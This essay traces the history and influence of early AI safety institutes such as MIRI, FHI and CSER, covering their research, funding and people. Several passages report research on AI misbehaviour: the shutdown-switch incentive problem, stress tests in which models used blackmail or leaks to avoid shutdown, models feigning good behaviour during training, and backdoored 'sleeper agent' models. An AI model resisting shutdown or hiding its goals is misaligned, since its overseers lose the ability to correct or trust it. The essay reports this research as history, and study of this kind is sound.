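The first AI safety institutes had far more time than an institute founded after the attack of July 2026 could expect. Almost twenty years passed between the founding of the Singularity Institute in July 2000 and OpenAI's release of GPT-3, an early large language model, in June 2020. For most of that time, hardly anyone else worked on AI safety. This period is the closest thing to a test of founding institutes early, although nobody can know what would have happened without them.

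The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, spent less of its head start on technical research than its age suggests. MIRI gives roughly these phases:

| Years | Main focus |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI quickly |
| About 2003 to 2005 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006 to 2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
| 2013 to 2016 | Mathematical research on idealised agents |
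| 2017 to 2020 | Alignment research that needed more engineering |
| 2021 to 2022 | Looking for a new plan |
| From 2023 | Policy and communications |

Technical work on alignment was the main focus for at most about eleven of the first twenty years, and eight of those came after 2012.

### Mathematics for machines that nobody could build

MIRI called its main programme "agent foundations". Its researchers tried to work out how an ideally rational machine would reason and make decisions, hoping that developers could then choose designs they understood.

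The early AI safety organisations began with uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but no computer has time to work them all out. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproved statements. They treated each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices are good enough if no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. For example, if tickets on claims that some very distant digit of π is a 7 kept selling for 30 cents, a trader could get rich by selling them, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. The method provably works, but it needs far too much computing time for practical use.

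They also studied decisions by programs that have copies. Suppose two copies of one program each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and score as follows:

| | Copy 2 cooperates | Copy 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 cooperates | 3 each | 0 for copy 1, 5 for copy 2 |
| Copy 1 defects | 5 for copy 1, 0 for copy 2 | 1 each |

The standard analysis of a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent treats the other copy's choice as fixed. Defecting then always scores higher, earning 5 instead of 3 if the other copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects, so both copies defect and get 1. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that two copies running the same calculation will reach the same answer, so either both cooperate and get 3 or both defect and get 1. On their theory, both copies cooperate.

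Another problem was how to build a machine that people can switch off. Suppose a machine scores 10 for finishing its task and 0 if someone shuts it down first. With a 20% chance of a shutdown, its expected score is

$$0.8 \times 10 = 8$$

and disabling the switch raises this to 10. If the designers award more than 10 points for a shutdown, the machine scores best by getting someone to press the switch. If they award exactly 10, both incentives disappear, but so does any incentive to keep the switch working. Researchers from MIRI and FHI set out this problem in 2015 and found no complete solution.

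In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to projects that needed more engineering, and it kept many of the results private for fear of helping AI developers. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy and one of 17 experts interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought groups like MIRI had been too secretive. *Big Picture AI Safety* also explains that secret research gets little criticism from people with other views. MIRI already lacked feedback because it had no capable machines to test, and secrecy left it with even less.

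### What today's methods owe to it

The most widely used method for making AI models behave well is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated in 2017. People compare two outputs, A and B, and choose the one they prefer. A second network learns to give each output a score $r$ so that

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

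If output A scores one point higher than output B, the network predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Further training then pushes the main model towards high-scoring outputs. The 2017 experiments used video games and simulated robots. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) counted 25 papers on RLHF and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Companies now routinely use RLHF to build products.

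Other current methods also start from a trained model, and none of them depends on Garrabrant's method or the theory about copies. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal calculations mean, and evaluators test what the model can do. Researchers in AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered, assume a model may be working against its users and look for ways to stop it doing damage.

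MIRI's questions have lasted better than its mathematics. In June 2025 Anthropic published stress tests of 16 models, in which models resorted to blackmail or leaks to avoid a shutdown, so researchers can now study the off-switch problem by experiment. While Evan Hubinger was at MIRI, he and several co-authors described how a model might behave well in training just to avoid being changed. He later led a 2024 study at Anthropic, *Sleeper Agents*, in which his team trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

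Researchers could design these experiments sooner because they already had a precise form of the question of whether an AI agent might resist being switched off. But someone would surely have asked that question once such agents existed, so it is hard to say how much credit the early work deserves for the experiments.

### Largely failed

MIRI's leaders have judged their own research more harshly than most outsiders have. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He was referring to the engineering projects, but MIRI has since written that the whole field, including MIRI, has made little progress compared with what is needed.

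In its 2024 update, MIRI said alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. It planned to continue some research but prioritise policy and communications. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Until recently its leaders had thought such an agreement less promising than a technical solution. They changed their minds because they had lost hope in the research and because the public had responded better than they expected to their 2023 warnings.

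In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) set out a plan to tell policymakers, their advisers and the general public bluntly that it wanted frontier AI development shut down worldwide. It rejected advice to be more diplomatic because many other groups were already taking that approach. As a more modest first step, it asked governments and laboratories to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development if they decided to.

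Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was still what the organisation did best. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards, and expected more from persuading laboratories and scientists than from seeking major laws within three years.

A reader of the update thought the leaders had given up on research too easily. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, and the problem became tractable only when Einstein dropped the assumption behind the search. MIRI's failure is therefore better evidence against its own approach than against alignment research in general.

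### How far nearsightedness explains the failure

Ord suggested in 2014 that specific research done so early might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. MIRI's record fits this fairly well. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, said past theory-only projects "did not work that well", and two interviewees criticised MIRI for relying on idealised models of agents.

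Distance from the danger was only part of the problem. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) notes that MIRI's 2014 research agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the use of large neural networks that learn from data. Deep learning had transformed image recognition two years earlier, so MIRI's researchers could have seen its future importance without special foresight.

The projects of 2017 are better evidence. MIRI's engineering work and RLHF both date from that year, equally long before ChatGPT, but MIRI's work largely failed while RLHF became standard practice. Nearsightedness alone would have hurt both about equally. RLHF had an advantage because its inventors tested it on neural networks, which developers went on to scale up.

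Hubinger argues that theory was the best early researchers could do because they had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He thinks the best work is now all empirical. His defence of the early theory is convincing for 2005 and reasonable for 2013, but weaker for 2017, when Christiano and his colleagues were already running useful experiments on small systems.

Other people might have developed RLHF before long, since any company selling a chatbot needs one that follows instructions. The safety organisations may therefore have done useful work several years early without making a lasting difference.

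### From two institutes to a thousand people

Capacity grew much faster than technical understanding. In 2014 FHI and MIRI did almost all the work explicitly aimed at AI safety, spending $1.75 million between them. By 2016, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes and total spending had reached about $6.6 million. Even so, MIRI's seven research fellows were still the largest technical group, and DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers.

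*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the field's 2024 funding at $111.2 million, excluding what AI companies spent on their own safety teams. That is 64 times the 2014 figure, or growth of about 51% a year, though the two estimates count somewhat different things. About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, according to a rough count that mainly covers dedicated organisations and so misses many academics.

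Until about 2020, almost all funding for AI safety came from philanthropy, most of it from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). Governments began funding it on a large scale in 2023. By mid-2026, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* had recorded about $159 million from Britain for its AI Security Institute and related programmes, and $36.5 million from Canada for its own institute.

Part of the growth was fragile. The FTX Future Fund, funded by Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, opened in February 2022 and gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety in about six months. When FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and some recipients had to return their grants.

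Several people can be traced from the early groups to the organisations that now build, test or regulate AI:

- Hubinger went from MIRI to Anthropic. Several other researchers had already left MIRI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI by early 2017.
- Buck Shlegeris worked at MIRI before he helped found Redwood Research, which reported on the Hugging Face attack in 2026. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for Redwood and similar groups.
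- Christiano wrote a paper with MIRI researchers as a student. He later worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team became METR, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's institute.
- Jade Leung helped build a group at FHI that studied the governance of AI. She moved to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British government's institute.

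These examples are biased in favour of the early institutes, because the list leaves out people who left the field. Still, they show how someone can gain experience in a small research group and use it years later in an organisation that nobody had planned at the time. Such experience, which was useful even when the research didn't succeed, is what Ord meant by general-purpose resources.

### What became of FHI and CSER

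FHI contributed more through ideas and people than through technical results. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* there, and the AI safety field began to grow quickly after it came out in 2014. Ord also wrote *The Precipice*, a widely read book on existential risk, there. FHI's governance group became a separate organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021.

In 2020, the year GPT-3 appeared, Oxford's philosophy faculty, to which FHI belonged, stopped it from raising funds or hiring. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024, less than six months after Britain had announced its own AI safety institute. The university gave FHI the respectability its founders wanted, but could also shut it down. Founders who expect their subject to become urgent in twenty years need an organisation that will still be able to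 hire when that happens.

CSER is still open and has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023. It studies biological, environmental and other dangers as well as AI. In 2025 it had only about three people working on AI safety, compared with roughly 75 at Britain's AI Security Institute. But it also helped start a second Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which concentrates on AI.

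### The companies that early concern helped to create

People worried about AI also helped found and fund the companies now building it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that concern about safety was a large part of his motivation. He and Demis Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 Singularity Institute conference. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led the first major investment in Anthropic. OpenAI's founders gave safety as a main reason for starting the company, and the researchers who founded Anthropic left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't careful enough.

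Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing an opponent, so he may have exaggerated, but he helped make that decision.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, nearly three times what *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* had projected the whole field would spend that year. The grant made up about 70% of Open Philanthropy's funding for technical safety in 2017.

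Five of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, said that if people who worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect something had gone wrong. Competition between the three AI companies may have brought powerful AI closer and encouraged them to cut corners.

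The effect on timing could easily outweigh everything the early researchers did directly. Suppose an average of 15 people worked on AI safety from 2005 to 2014 (an invented figure), which comes to 150 person-years. The 1,100 people in the field in 2025 would take

$$\frac{150}{1{,}100} \times 52 \approx 7 \text{ weeks}$$

to do as much. If early concern brought dangerous AI forward by even two months, it cost the field more labour at the end than it had provided in that first decade. This comparison would be unfair if the early work had a lot of serial depth. It also leaves out the people whom the first researchers recruited. But few later methods build on steps taken before 2015, so the case for the early groups depends heavily on recruitment.

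The companies would probably have appeared without the warnings, although perhaps later. University researchers in Toronto made the image recognition breakthrough of 2012, and a Google team invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Neither advance depended on the safety movement. But OpenAI was unusually willing to bet on making language models much larger, which may have sped up progress by years.

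Some argue that it is still better to have worried people in charge. Jamie Bernardi, another interviewee, thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT introduced the public to AI and brought politicians into the debate. Anthropic has also paid for some of the best-known research on interpretability. But companies can change their priorities. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, but disbanded the team ten months later.

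According to a comment on *The AI people have been right a lot*, Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, about $37.8 billion at the valuation the commenter used. If much of that goes to AI safety, organisations that are supposed to scrutinise Anthropic may in turn come to depend on money that rises and falls with its share price.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much time was lost because of early concern, or of how much caution it added inside the companies. A reasonable person could conclude from this evidence that the early movement has done harm overall, but the view that it had no influence is much harder to defend.

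### If the founders had waited ten years

Suppose the Singularity Institute had opened in 2010, FHI in 2015 and CSER in 2022. The delay would have made no difference today only if all of the following were true:

- Today's safety methods owe nothing to the research of the early years.
- The people who now work in laboratories, evaluators and governments would have found the subject just as early by another route.
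- The donors would have arrived when they did.
- The AI companies would have started at the same time, with the same attitude to risk.

The claim about research is nearly true, since the mathematics has had little use. The claim about donors looks false. Tallinn became interested after reading Yudkowsky's essays around 2009, and later helped found CSER and the Future of Life Institute. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he mostly funds, gave about $53 million to AI safety between 2019 and 2024. Even if MIRI and FHI had spent $1.75 million on AI safety every year from 2000 to 2014, which is surely too high, their total would be about $26 million. Interesting Tallinn may therefore have brought in about twice as much money for AI safety as the two institutes had spent on it.

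Yudkowsky could have written those essays without an institute, though, and Bostrom had published on superintelligence before FHI existed. The institutes gave them salaries and colleagues, and without that support the essays and the book might have come out later or not at all. But it was the writing that drew people in, so the exact founding dates matter less than they seem to.

A sceptical comment on *The AI people have been right a lot* suggests that the ideas would have spread anyway, because films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already made them familiar. The commenter also thinks companies would have done most of the safety research for commercial reasons, as customers don't want products they can't understand. The first point is weaker than the second, because Dylan Matthews, who wrote the post, dismissed AI risk as a journalist in 2015, decades after both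 films came out. He now says he was clearly wrong, and that the people he met at a conference that year did important work because they took the technology seriously before it existed. He works for Coefficient Giving, which funds much of this work, so he isn't a neutral judge.

A reply to the sceptic credited the movement with helping to bring about better-staffed government institutes, independent evaluators and training programmes, but conceded that these were only steps towards making AI safe. AI hadn't yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

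If the field had started ten years later, it would still be larger in 2026 than it was in 2016, when its largest team had seven people, because much of its growth was a response to advances in AI. The number of people rose by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, and *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records more new organisations in 2024 than in any other year. Governments would probably have founded institutes after ChatGPT whatever had happened in 2005. But they would have found fewer experienced people to hire, and training them takes several years. A ten-year delay might therefore have left the field two or three years less ready when officials began to ask for help.

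Hindsight also makes waiting seem safer than it was. In 2005 no one could rule out dangerous AI by 2020, the kind of early arrival Cotton-Barratt wanted people to prepare for. If it had come in 2020, an FHI founded in 2015 would have had five years to prepare instead of fifteen.

### Whether early founders set the wrong questions

Later founders might also have made better choices. Nine of the 17 interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Bernardi pointed out that both had expected a machine that reasons its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas today's models get most of their ability from huge amounts of human data. Four interviewees said too many people in the field adopt the opinions of a few leaders.

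Readers of MIRI's communications plan made similar complaints. One wrote that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving program, mocked neural networks and played down the importance of computing power. Another said that the evidence had confirmed no major prediction of MIRI's in twenty years, so MIRI hadn't earned its confidence that AI will kill everyone. A defender answered that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps towards it, as with the climate in 2100. The critics replied that a climate scientist who forecasts 2100 can usually say something about 2040 as well. Their reply is a fair reason to give MIRI's specific forecasts less weight, though the basic worry about losing control of very capable machines doesn't depend on how people build them.

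The founders don't seem to have set the technical agenda for long. In the events that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records, philosophical and strategic work fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The early percentage is based on only nine events, but the drop is too large to be explained by the small sample. MIRI itself gave up its main research programme.

Their neglect of politics lasted longer. Three interviewees said the field had long underestimated public support and regulation, and Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments. Open Philanthropy didn't make its first very large grant for AI policy until 2019, when it committed $55 million over five years to found a research centre at Georgetown University. By then the Singularity Institute was 19 years old. If governments will have to slow AI down, as MIRI now thinks, this delay was a more serious mistake than the unused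 mathematics.

In January 2026, Toby Tremlett reposted Ord's essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked whether the effective altruism movement had divided its resources well since 2014. He added a poll on whether it should have put more into community growth and less into research. The user Mjreard thought it should have, because the movement still had too few talented and powerful people for such big problems and had repeatedly taken resources away from projects that were growing well. But Mjreard was wary of being too confident, since the decade had been a marked success. Ulf Graf also favoured growth and mentioned the School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose careers that do good. Clara Torres Latorre said her answer largely reflected her view that the discussion is dominated too much by people who expect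 AI soon.

Three comments are a small sample, and the poll was based on the assumption that growth and research compete for the same effort. In a 2014 comment on the original essay, a reader questioned this assumption, arguing that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about research attracts people who like to talk. The careers of Hubinger and Shlegeris support that argument. MIRI's projects mostly failed as research, but they gave able people a reason to join the field and several years of practice at thinking about the problem.
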